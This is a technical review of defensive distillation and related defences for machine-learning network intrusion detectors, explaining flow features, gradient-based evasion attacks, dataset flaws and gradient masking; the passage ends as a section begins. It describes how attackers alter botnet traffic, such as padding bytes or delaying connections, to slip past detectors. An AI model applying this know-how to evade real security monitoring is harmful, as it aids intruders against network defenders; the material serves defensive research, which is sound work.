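# Distillation and feature reduction as defences for machine-learning network intrusion detection

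## How a learned intrusion detector works and how it can be evaded

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Older systems compare traffic with signatures, which are patterns from catalogued attacks. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, point out that signatures produce few false alarms but miss new attacks. In a machine-learning system, engineers instead train a model on traffic labelled "benign" or "malicious", and the model then assigns one of these labels to new traffic.

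An attacker can sometimes evade such a model by altering malicious traffic slightly so that the model labels it benign. Proposed defences include defensive distillation, which trains the detector on the probabilities another model assigns to each class, and feature reduction, which gives the detector fewer inputs. To judge either defence, we need to know where the inputs come from and how an attacker chooses the changes.

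### From packets to a verdict

Suppose an office computer carries a bot, malware that takes orders from a distant server. The bot contacts the server, and they exchange ten packets. A separate program condenses these packets into a network flow, a record that summarises one connection between two endpoints, and many detectors examine only this record. According to *Hardening Random Forest Cyber Detectors Against Adversarial Attacks* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2019), flow records take less storage than full packets, are faster to analyse and raise fewer privacy concerns because they omit the packets' contents.

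CICFlowMeter, a widely used tool, groups packets into flows if they have the same two addresses, two ports and transport protocol. The first packet determines which direction counts as "forward". A flow ends when the connection closes or a time limit runs out. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen's *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* gives that limit as 120 seconds for the dataset it examined.

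The program computes features from the flow, which are the numbers and categories that the detector receives as input. Some are direct measurements, and others, called derived features, are calculated from those measurements. The table shows a few features of the invented bot connection before and after the attacker changes the bot to hold the connection open for six more seconds and pad its outgoing packets with 1,000 bytes of junk.

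| Feature | Original | After the two changes | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | TCP | TCP | measured |
| Duration | 4 s | 10 s | measured |
| Outgoing bytes | 1,200 | 2,200 | measured |
| Incoming bytes | 800 | 800 | measured |
| Total packets | 10 | 10 | measured |
| Total bytes | 2,000 | 3,000 | derived: outgoing + incoming |
| Bytes per second | 500 | 300 | derived: total bytes ÷ duration |
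| Packets per second | 2.5 | 1 | derived: packets ÷ duration |
| Bytes per packet | 200 | 300 | derived: total bytes ÷ packets |
| Outgoing/incoming ratio | 1.5 | 2.75 | derived: outgoing ÷ incoming |

The attacker's two actions changed seven numbers. Apruzzese and colleagues work with 20 features of this sort, and their attack procedure recomputes the dependent ones after every change. CICFlowMeter produces many more features. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's official description of one dataset, *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS*, lists more than 80, many of them means, standard deviations and rates based on the same few underlying quantities.

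Models need numbers on comparable scales, so engineers usually turn each categorical feature into a set of columns that hold 0 or 1, and rescale each numerical feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the experiments in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), this produces 123 inputs per flow. The model uses this list of numbers, called the feature vector, to classify the flow.

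### Neural networks and random forests

A neural network passes the vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer outputs one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. With a logit of 1 for "benign" and 3 for "malicious", the probabilities are about 0.12 and 0.88, so the detector flags the flow.

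Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. A common choice is $J = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is about 0.13 if the flow really is malicious and about 2.1 if it is benign. Backpropagation computes how fast the loss would change with a tiny change in each weight. This list of rates is called a gradient, and training uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Backpropagation can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows the direction in which changing each feature would raise the loss, and how steeply. Running a detector doesn't require this second gradient, but an attacker can use it to help choose which features to change and in which direction.

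A random forest has no useful gradient for an attacker to follow. It consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of threshold tests to a flow, such as whether its duration is above 3.5 seconds or it has fewer than 12 packets, and then votes for a class. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a forest of 100 trees in which 69 vote for one class and 31 for the other. The majority determines the verdict, and the share of votes, 0.69, can serve as a probability. That share is a step function of the input. Lengthening the connection by a hundredth of a second almost always leaves it unchanged, because no tree crosses a threshold. When a change does cross a threshold, the share jumps. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere and undefined at the jumps. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) notes that gradient attacks need a differentiable model, so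 attacking tree ensembles requires dedicated methods or search by trial and error.

An attacker can evade a detector without using gradients. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, describe an experiment on botnet traffic in which the attack added random amounts to three features: bytes exchanged, duration and packets. The share of malicious flows that a random forest caught fell from 0.97 to 0.34, and the share that a neural network caught fell to 0.31.

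### Choosing the alteration

An evasion attack alters a malicious input at detection time so that the model classifies it as benign, whereas a poisoning attack tampers with the training data beforehand. The random additions described above are an evasion attack. Gradient-based attacks use the model's gradients to choose which changes to make, and most of the laboratory evidence on neural detectors comes from a few such attacks.

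The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes one step:

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

where $x$ is the original feature vector, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ is the correct class and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by the same amount, $\epsilon$.

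The method ignores steepness because, over a short distance, the loss is roughly a linear function of the input. If no feature may move by more than $\epsilon$, a linear function rises most when every feature moves the full $\epsilon$ in its own uphill direction, however steep or shallow the slope. The predicted rise is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Goodfellow and his co-authors took the success of such a crude method as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. In one of their tests on images, with full access to the model, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

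Some papers print the formula with a minus sign. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) does this because it describes a targeted attack, which lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants. The original version raises the loss for the correct class instead. For a detector with two classes and the loss above, both versions take the same step.

One step on a curved surface can overshoot or go astray. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, computes a fresh gradient after each, and clips the result so that no feature ends up more than $\epsilon$ from its starting value:

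$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y)\right)\right)$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point within the permitted region, which lowers the risk that a poor starting point spoils the search. In elShehaby and Matrawy's tests on network flows, BIM and PGD generally beat FGSM, so a defence that stops only FGSM has stopped what is generally the weakest of the three attacks.

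The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) instead changes a few features by a large amount and leaves the rest alone. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, with one entry for each pair of output class and input feature. The attack uses it to score each feature, giving a high score if a change would raise the probability of the target class and lower that of the others. It then changes the highest-scoring feature by a fixed amount, recomputes the table and repeats until the classification changes or it reaches the limit on how many features it may alter. (Versions for images often change two pixels at a time.) With only two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so any change that raises the probability of "benign" lowers that of "malicious" by the same amount. The score then depends only on how strongly each feature affects the probability of "benign" in the desired direction.

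### Two ways to limit an alteration

Any model will give a wrong answer if the attacker can replace the input entirely, so experiments set a perturbation budget in one of two ways. FGSM, BIM and PGD limit how much each feature can change, but not how many features change. The largest change in any single feature is usually called the $L_\infty$ norm (*Feature Squeezing*, 2017). JSMA limits the number of features that change (the $L_0$ measure), but each can change as far as its valid range allows.

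The difference can reverse a conclusion about whether a defence works. For example, two toy detectors might each use five standardised features. Both compute a margin, the malicious logit minus the benign one, and flag a flow when the margin is above zero. Both initially give the flow in question a margin of 1.0. In detector A, the first feature has a weight of 2.0 and the other four have weights of 0.5 each. In detector B, all five have weights of 0.8. The weights sum to 4.0 in both detectors.

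| Attack | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| All five features, at most 0.2 each | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, flagged | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, flagged |
| All five features, at most 0.3 each | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, evaded | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, evaded |
| One feature, at most 1.0 | 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0, evaded | 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, flagged |

Detectors A and B are equally robust to FGSM at every value of $\epsilon$, but B is much more robust than A to a one-feature attack. An experiment that runs only one of these attacks gives a correct result for that attack, but the result does not apply to the other kind of budget.

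The practical meaning of $\epsilon$ also depends on the feature. On standardised flow features, $\epsilon = 0.3$ means three tenths of a standard deviation. If durations in the training data have a standard deviation of 20 seconds, that is six seconds, which a bot can easily wait. If byte counts have a standard deviation of 50,000, it is 15,000 bytes, far more than the whole bot connection in the first table. In a column that records "TCP: yes or no" as 1 or 0, a change of 0.3 has no meaning. In image papers, $\epsilon$ refers to pixel brightness, so a value of 0.3 there can't be compared with 0.3 in a network paper.

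### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

In their basic form, the gradient attacks above all assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's parameters. Black-box attackers do not know the parameters, but they differ in what else they know and can do. Alatwi and Morisset describe one who changes a few features at a time, sends the result to the detector, and infers from the response, or from silence, whether it got through. Another might train their own model and find inputs that fool it, hoping for transfer, the tendency of such inputs to fool other models trained for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues assume a more limited attacker, who cannot interact with the detector, does not know its algorithm, parameters or features, and guesses only that its training data included flows from similar malware.

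White-box tests are defensible because a detector that survives an attacker who knows everything about it should also survive a weaker one. elShehaby and Matrawy adopt the white-box assumption for this reason, though they call such access highly unrealistic for deployed systems. But a white-box attack's high success rate is weak evidence of how often a real intruder would succeed.

What the attacker can alter matters at least as much. A feature-space attack edits the numbers that the model receives, while a traffic-space attack edits the packets from which the flow program computes those numbers. *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks Against Machine Learning in Network Security* (Ibitoye, Abou-Khamis and colleagues, 2019) uses this distinction to classify the literature, but replaces "traffic space" with the more general term "problem space".

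The gap is narrow for images because a pixel can take nearly any value whatever its neighbours do, but flow features depend on one another. Applied to the table of the bot connection, FGSM might raise the duration and the bytes per second while lowering the total bytes, a combination that no set of packets could produce. Alatwi and Morisset describe a study by Abusnaina and colleagues in which attackers with full access to a neural detector fooled it 99.84% of the time using generic attacks of this family. Abusnaina and colleagues nonetheless judged these attacks unsuitable for the task, because actual packets must be able to produce the altered flow.

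Altered traffic must still carry out the attack, as well as being arithmetically consistent. IDSGAN, which generates adversarial traffic records, was meant to leave unchanged every feature that an attack depends on. Alatwi and Morisset object that it altered two such features, which weakens the claim that the attack still works.

A common compromise between the two extremes is to edit the records only in ways that packets could plausibly reproduce. Apruzzese and colleagues allow only increases in duration, bytes and packets, arguing that a bot can wait or send junk without changing its logic. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* changes only features the attacker controls, counts how often the results violate the arithmetic relationships between features, and repeats the experiment with those relationships enforced. This approach is more convincing than unrestricted FGSM,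 but it still only edits records, and nobody has sent the corresponding packets.

### Counting successes

Three measures recur in the experiments. Let TP be the number of malicious flows that the detector flags, FN the number it misses, and FP the number of benign flows it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

The detection rate is also called recall. Many papers also report the F1-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs that change the model's answer from correct to incorrect.

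Suppose a test set holds 1,000 malicious and 20,000 benign flows, and the detector flags 950 of the malicious flows and 50 of the benign ones. Precision and detection rate are both 0.95. Now the attacker alters all the malicious flows, and 300 of the 950 evade detection. The attack success rate is 0.30 and the detection rate drops to 0.65, but precision falls only to 0.93 because the benign traffic hasn't changed. Precision is therefore nearly useless as a sign of evasion. The attack success rate can also mislead, because its definition includes benign flows that the attack causes the detector to classify as malicious. Unless an experiment alters only malicious flows, its success rate counts some false alarms as successful attacks.

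### The datasets and their faults

Much of the evidence on network traffic comes from a few public datasets. One of them, CTU-13, consists of thirteen captures of botnet traffic that researchers at the Czech Technical University in Prague recorded in 2011, according to the Stratosphere Laboratory's *The CTU-13 Dataset*. It holds about 20.6 million flows, of which some 444,000, or roughly 2%, are malicious, by the counts that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. The Stratosphere Laboratory states that its researchers labelled every flow by hand. "Normal" traffic comes from hosts that the researchers had verified, and "background" is all other traffic, whose nature they do not know for sure, according to the laboratory's *Datasets Overview* (2015). Apruzzese and colleagues count background traffic as benign, so some of their false alarms could be correct detections.

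The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity and Canada's Communications Security Establishment created CSE-CIC-IDS2018 by simulating attacks on a network they built on Amazon's cloud. The network had 420 victim machines, 30 victim servers and 50 attacker machines. They ran seven attack scenarios, including password guessing, denial of service, a botnet and infiltration from inside. The dataset follows a smaller one from the same institute, CIC-IDS2017. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) notes that CICFlowMeter and its feature set, which both datasets share, have themselves become popular with researchers.

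That popularity is a problem because CICFlowMeter had a bug. Each side of a TCP connection sends a FIN packet when it has no more data to send, and the connection ends only when both have done so. The tool closed the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets became a separate flow, usually two packets long, with the same label as the original connection. Engelen and colleagues found that these fragments made up 25.9% of all flows in CIC-IDS2017.

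The labels were also faulty, because the institute marked flows as malicious by the addresses involved and the time of day, without checking their contents. Many "attacks" were connections in which the attacker sent no data. After Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows and set the empty ones aside, the bot class shrank from 1,956 flows to 738, and one class of web attack from 652 to 27. A random forest trained on the original data had learned to recognise bots partly by their failed connections. Its F1-score on bots rose from 0.60 to 0.99 after the corrections, but its overall accuracy was 0.99 both before and after, so the problem was not visible from accuracy alone. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, by Lanvin and colleagues, reports further flaws in the labels and in the packet capture.

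The 2018 release inherited some of these problems and added others. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) found errors in both datasets, in how the attacks were staged and in the features, documentation and labels, and published a rebuilt version. Their rebuilding instructions, published as *CNS2022 Code* (2022), start by deleting a stray file that duplicates the previous day's traffic. *NetSentry* (2022) reports that two of the 2018 attack classes, one of password guessing and one of denial of service, contain only SYN and RST packets, which open and reset connections.

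These faults distort evasion research as well as accuracy figures. If a detector has learned that short fragments or failed connections mean "attack", an evasion experiment measures how easily those accidental patterns can be disturbed, and a defence may look good or bad for reasons unrelated to malicious behaviour. Results on the original releases therefore deserve less weight. elShehaby and Matrawy use the corrected 2018 data.

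Even the corrected data have limits. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) reports that the repaired CICFlowMeter still lacks the standard active timeout, which ordinary flow-metering tools use to split a long connection into several records even while packets keep arriving. A detector trained on these flows would therefore encounter differently split connections in a real network. *ConCap* (2025) reports that the tool also received more than 30 updates between the release of the corrected datasets in October 2022 and August 2024, some of which changed or added features. As a result, two experiments on the corrected data can use different feature values for the same packets.

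## Defensive distillation and its effect on gradients

Distillation began as a way to shrink neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained a large network, recorded the probabilities it gave to each class, and trained a smaller network to reproduce them, so that the smaller network could do the same task on a phone or a sensor. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) also trained a second network on the first one's probabilities, but kept it the same size as the first. They called this method defensive distillation, and the attack they tried on the second network almost always failed.

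### The procedure

The method relies on the softmax temperature, a number $T$ by which the softmax divides the logits:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

With $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. A higher $T$ gives softer probabilities. The logits of 1 and 3 that gave "malicious" a probability of 0.88 in the earlier softmax example give it only 0.55 at $T = 10$, and this probability approaches 0.5 as $T$ grows. The class with the highest logit has the highest probability at any temperature, so changing $T$ on a trained network changes its confidence but not its predicted class.

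Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the labelled data, with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run every training sample through the teacher, still at $T$, and record the probabilities. These are the soft labels.
3. Train a new network with the same architecture on the same samples, again at $T$, using the soft labels as targets in place of the original labels.
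4. Deploy this distilled network with the temperature set back to 1.

The original labels, or hard labels, give the correct class a 1 and every other class a 0. A soft label holds more information. Papernot and colleagues use the example of a badly written 7, to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The distilled network learns from this that the two digits look alike. Soft labels add less information for an intrusion detector with only two classes, because each label amounts to a single number, the probability that the flow is malicious.

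### Why the gradients shrink

Papernot and colleagues explain this effect in terms of smoothness. Hard labels push a network towards total confidence on every training sample, even an ambiguous one, so it fits the samples too tightly. Soft labels reduce that pressure. The distilled network's output should then change less when inputs near each sample change slightly, which leaves an attacker with smaller gradients and forces larger alterations.

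The training loss is lowest when the distilled network reproduces the teacher's probabilities exactly, so ideal training would produce a copy of the teacher, including its weaknesses. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" acknowledges this problem and attributes the benefit of distillation to real training never reaching that minimum.

Their mathematical argument starts from the derivative of a probability with respect to an input feature $x_j$:

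$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\left(\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\,\frac{\partial z_l}{\partial x_j}\right)$$

For a detector with two classes this becomes much simpler. Let $p$ be the probability of "malicious" and $m$ the margin, the malicious logit minus the benign one. Then

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{T}\,p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j}$$

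Papernot and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature shrinks every derivative if the logits stay fixed, because each derivative contains the factor $1/T$ and the logits are divided by $T$. They then suggest that training stores this lower sensitivity in the weights, so that it remains when $T$ is set back to 1. They present this as an intuition and add that "further formal analysis is needed".

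The argument has two gaps. First, a higher temperature can enlarge the derivative even when the logits are fixed. With a margin of 5, the factor $p(1-p)/T$ rises from 0.0066 at $T = 1$ to 0.035 at $T = 2$, and it begins to fall only once $T$ exceeds about two thirds of the margin. Second, and more seriously, the logits don't stay fixed, because the network learns them while the softmax is dividing them by $T$.

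*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) explains how lowering the temperature after training saturates the softmax. The teacher is trained to give the correct class a probability close to 1. If the softmax divides the logits by a temperature $T$ of 100, the teacher can reach the same probability by learning logits about 100 times larger. The distilled network also learns large logits, because it is trained at the same temperature to match the teacher's probabilities. When the defender sets $T$ back to 1, the logits are no longer scaled down, and the softmax saturates, giving one class a probability of practically 1 and the rest practically 0.

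Carlini and Wagner checked this on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 (standard deviation 6.4) in an ordinary network and 482 (standard deviation 457) in one distilled at $T = 100$, about 83 times as much.

### A detector with two classes

Suppose an ordinary detector computes a margin of 5 for a malicious flow. A second detector trained at $T = 40$ needs a margin of 200 to be equally confident during training, since 200/40 = 5.

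| | Trained at T = 1 | Trained at T = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 5 | 200 |
| Probability of "malicious" at the training temperature | 0.9933 | 0.9933 |
| Probability of "benign" once deployed at T = 1 | 0.0067 | about $10^{-87}$ |
| Factor $p(1-p)$ at T = 1 | 0.0066 | about $10^{-87}$ |
| The same factor in single precision | 0.0066 | 0 |

Single precision, the 32-bit number format common in machine learning, can't represent a positive number smaller than about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the factor as zero. The margin's derivative, $\partial m/\partial x_j$, is 40 times larger in the second detector because all the logits have grown, but its product with the factor is still zero.

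FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component. For a malicious flow, the gradient of the loss at $T = 1$ is $-(1-p)\,\partial m/\partial x_j$. Suppose both detectors are linear with five standardised features, each weighted 4 in the ordinary detector and 160 in the one trained at $T = 40$.

For the ordinary detector, each component of the gradient is about −0.027. Because every component is negative, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$ lowers every feature by 0.3. This reduces the margin by 5 × 0.3 × 4 = 6, from 5 to −1, so the flow evades detection.

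Against the detector trained at $T = 40$, each component is about $-2 \times 10^{-85}$ in exact arithmetic. The sign of that number is also −1, so FGSM ought to take the same step, which would lower the margin from 200 to −40 and evade this detector too. But the computer has rounded the gradient to zero, and the sign of zero is zero:

$$x_{adv} = x + 0.3 \cdot \operatorname{sign}(0) = x$$

When the gradient is zero, FGSM returns the original flow and the detector flags it, so the defence appears to have worked. But a different alteration, well within the perturbation budget, would still have evaded the detector. Researchers call it gradient masking when a defence makes gradients useless to an attack but leaves inputs that fool the model.

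In this example, small gradients alone would not protect against FGSM, which ignores their size. The protection comes from rounding the gradients to zero. Double-precision arithmetic can store numbers down to about $10^{-308}$, so whether the attack succeeds could depend on the number format.

BIM repeats the gradient step, but it gets zero each time and never moves from the original input. PGD usually starts from a random point nearby, but if the softmax is saturated there as well, it stays at that point. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) applies FGSM and PGD to intrusion detectors. Its version of PGD starts from the unaltered input, so a zero gradient would make it return the original flow. JSMA can't rank the features if it takes its derivatives from the probabilities, because those derivatives are also zero.

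### The image experiments of 2015 and 2016

Papernot and colleagues tested their defence on two standard sets of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST, which holds 70,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained a nine-layer network for each. Without distillation, the networks correctly classified 99.51% of the MNIST test images and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones.

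The attacker had full access to the trained network and used JSMA. For each of 100 test images per dataset, the attack tried to make the network choose each of the nine wrong classes, giving 900 attempts per dataset. It could alter at most 112 features (pixels in MNIST, colour values in CIFAR-10), but could change each one drastically. The table gives the share of attempts that made the network choose the target class.

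| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 40 | 0.45% | 9.34% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives slightly different CIFAR-10 figures for $T = 20$, a fall from 89.9% to 16.76%.) The defence never changed accuracy in ordinary use by more than 1.37 percentage points on either dataset, and it sometimes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10.

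Papernot and colleagues measured gradients by computing the average size of the derivatives for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In the undefended network, 4,763 images had an average above 0.001, compared with 172 in the network distilled at $T = 100$. The number of images with an average below $10^{-40}$ rose from 8 to 7,908. They describe this as a $10^{30}$-fold reduction and interpret it as evidence of a smoother model.

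Rounding explains a factor of that size more naturally. The computations used single precision, where numbers below about $10^{-38}$ lose accuracy and still smaller ones are rounded to zero. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tested a distilled network and likewise found that most gradients were zero in this format.

The original results contain another sign of saturation. Papernot and colleagues averaged the network's confidence over the CIFAR-10 test images, counting its confidence in wrong answers as zero. At $T = 20$ the average was 81.06%, while the accuracy was 81.39%. The network must therefore have been about 99.6% confident, on average, in the answers it got right. A model that had learned from soft labels to be cautious about ambiguous images would be unlikely to be this confident once deployed.

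They also measured robustness as the average number of features the attack had to change. On MNIST it rose from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79% at $T = 20$, the increase of about 800% reported in the paper's abstract. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$. The MNIST figure is suspect because 13.79% of an image's 784 pixels is about 108, just short of the 112 at which the attack gave up. Since only 1.34% of the attempts at that temperature succeeded, the average probably reflects this limit more than the number of pixels an attacker would need to change. The attack's failure to find a small alteration also doesn't prove that none exists.

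The first paper left open how well the defence would work against attacks that alter every feature slightly. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) tested this with FGSM on the same MNIST network. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, on pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, FGSM succeeded on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images against the undefended network and on fewer than 1.5% against the network distilled at $T = 100$.

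None of these attacks was adapted to the defence. Papernot and colleagues had argued in 2015 that this hardly mattered, since they couldn't see how an attacker would exploit the knowledge that a network was distilled. Carlini and Wagner exploited that knowledge in the same month as the FGSM follow-up, defeating the defence with a slightly modified JSMA.

### Temperature without soft labels

The evidence suggests that soft labels don't produce the protection. If they did, they should help at any temperature, and a high temperature without them should do little. But with distillation at $T = 1$, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it succeeded 92.78% of the time, more often than with no distillation. The test isn't perfect, because soft labels recorded at $T = 1$ are often close to hard ones.

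Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, tried the opposite combination, training single networks on hard labels at a raised temperature and deploying them at $T = 1$. These are the first and last steps of defensive distillation, without the soft labels or the second network. On CIFAR-10 they ran 20 steps of PGD with full access to the model, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 8/255 of its range. A network trained at $T = 1$ classified none of the altered images correctly. Accuracy was 0.56% at $T = 10$, 91.09% at $T = 30$ and 94.29% at $T = 100$, the last almost equal to the network's accuracy on unaltered images. An optimisation attack developed by Carlini and Wagner, with the same limit on each pixel, cut the accuracy of the $T = 100$ network to 37.32%. This was far below its accuracy under PGD, though still above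 the 19.19% of the network trained at $T = 1$.

Xuan and colleagues explain the protection differently. In their networks, a high training temperature places each image at roughly equal distances from all the wrong classes, so an attack that accepts any wrong class has no clear direction to follow. They report no such protection against an attack that targets a particular wrong class. Their explanation needs at least three classes, because a detector that chooses between "benign" and "malicious" has only one wrong class for each input, and the attacker always knows which class to target.

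They also argue that running the attacks at $T = 1$ kept the gradients at their true strength. For a network with enlarged logits, however, the softmax saturates at $T = 1$. Their plots fit this reading, since PGD barely changed the logits of the networks trained at high temperatures.

A defender can produce the effect without special training. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes dividing a normally trained model's logits by a temperature far below 1 when the model is in use. A temperature of 1/40 multiplies the logits by 40, so the margin of 5 in the earlier example becomes 200. The model's verdicts stay the same, but its extreme confidence can disrupt an attack's search.

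Saturation, and the vanishing gradients it causes, doesn't fully explain why attacks fail. An attacker can avoid vanishing gradients by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing gradients. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, this revived an older optimisation attack but not FGSM, and the paper doesn't explain why FGSM still failed. JSMA can also avoid vanishing gradients by using derivatives of the logits, but it still fails. This version gives equal weight to changes in all the logits, including those of very unlikely classes, where a change has no visible effect on the probabilities. Larger logits make these irrelevant changes larger, and they can lead the attack to reject a useful alteration.

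Papernot and McDaniel later accepted much of this criticism. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they write that the defence destroys the gradients that attacks such as FGSM and JSMA need instead of reducing the model's error. They also refer to the original method's "numerical instabilities". Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 throughout.

### Distillation for other purposes

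Researchers in intrusion detection also use distillation for its original purpose, to fit a detector onto a small device. Benaddi, Jouhari and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection in IoT via SHAP-Guided Feature Pruning*, built one for sensors and household devices. They trained a large teacher on flow records from a public dataset, TON_IoT, whose features expand to 1,624 inputs after encoding. They then used the teacher to identify the 32 most informative inputs and trained a much smaller network, the student, on those alone. The student's loss combines hard and soft labels:

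$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{CE} + \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\sigma(z_t/T)\,\|\,\sigma(z_s/T)\right)$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary loss on the hard labels, $\sigma$ is the softmax, and $z_t$ and $z_s$ are the logits of the teacher and student. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. The factor $T^2$ keeps the distillation term's gradients at a suitable scale, as *Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes for the same kind of loss.

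This procedure differs from defensive distillation in its use of temperature as well as in the size of the second network. Benaddi and colleagues trained the teacher at $T = 1$ and softened its outputs, with temperatures of 2 to 4, only to compare them with the student's. The same $T$ divides both sets of logits, so the student can match the teacher with logits of ordinary size. The hard-label term, computed at $T = 1$, does not push the student to multiply its logits by $T$ either. There is therefore little reason to expect gradient masking from such a detector, let alone real robustness.

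As intended, the student was much smaller than the teacher and almost as accurate, with an F1-score, averaged over the classes, of 0.986 compared with 0.996. The table of results lists about 3,000 parameters for the student and 770,000 for the teacher, but the text gives 1,282 and 998,274. Benaddi and colleagues did not test the student against evasion and list adversarial perturbations among topics for future work. They warn that attacks in this dataset are so easy to separate from normal traffic that near-perfect scores mean little for a real network.

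Other recent papers use distillation for similar purposes. *Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight and Explainable Intrusion Detection in Resource-Constrained Consumer Devices* (2025) reports a student with 120,000 parameters, down from 263,000, and a response time of 34 milliseconds, down from 48. *Optimising Intrusion Detection Systems in Cloud-Edge Continuum with Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains detectors across nine separate clients with a temperature of 5. High accuracy after such compression is not evidence that a detector resists evasion.

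Another use of distillation aims to transfer robustness from the teacher to the student. The defender first uses adversarial training on the teacher, generating altered inputs as it trains and teaching it to classify them correctly. In adversarially robust distillation, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) credits to Goldblum and colleagues, the student then learns to match the teacher's probabilities even when an attack has altered the student's input. The student therefore trains on the kind of alteration it is meant to withstand, whereas defensive distillation uses only unaltered samples. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) cites research showing that the robustness comes from adversarial training and that distillation is only an efficient way to transfer it.

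The closest recent application to network security appears to be *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025), which covers radio signal classifiers rather than intrusion detectors. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that a more robust teacher often fails to make the student more robust and sometimes makes it less so. Its theoretical analysis, supported by tests on images, traces the harm to training samples from which the student can't learn a robust pattern. The student memorises noise when the teacher's predictions on these samples are confident, but memorises less and relies on the patterns it can learn when they are uncertain.

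## Why distilled neural networks can still be evaded

In the experiments of 2015 and 2016, JSMA and FGSM rarely found an altered image that fooled a distilled network. This does not establish that the network is robust. A gradient-based attack is a search, and it can fail for lack of a usable direction to follow even when many inputs within the perturbation budget would fool the model.

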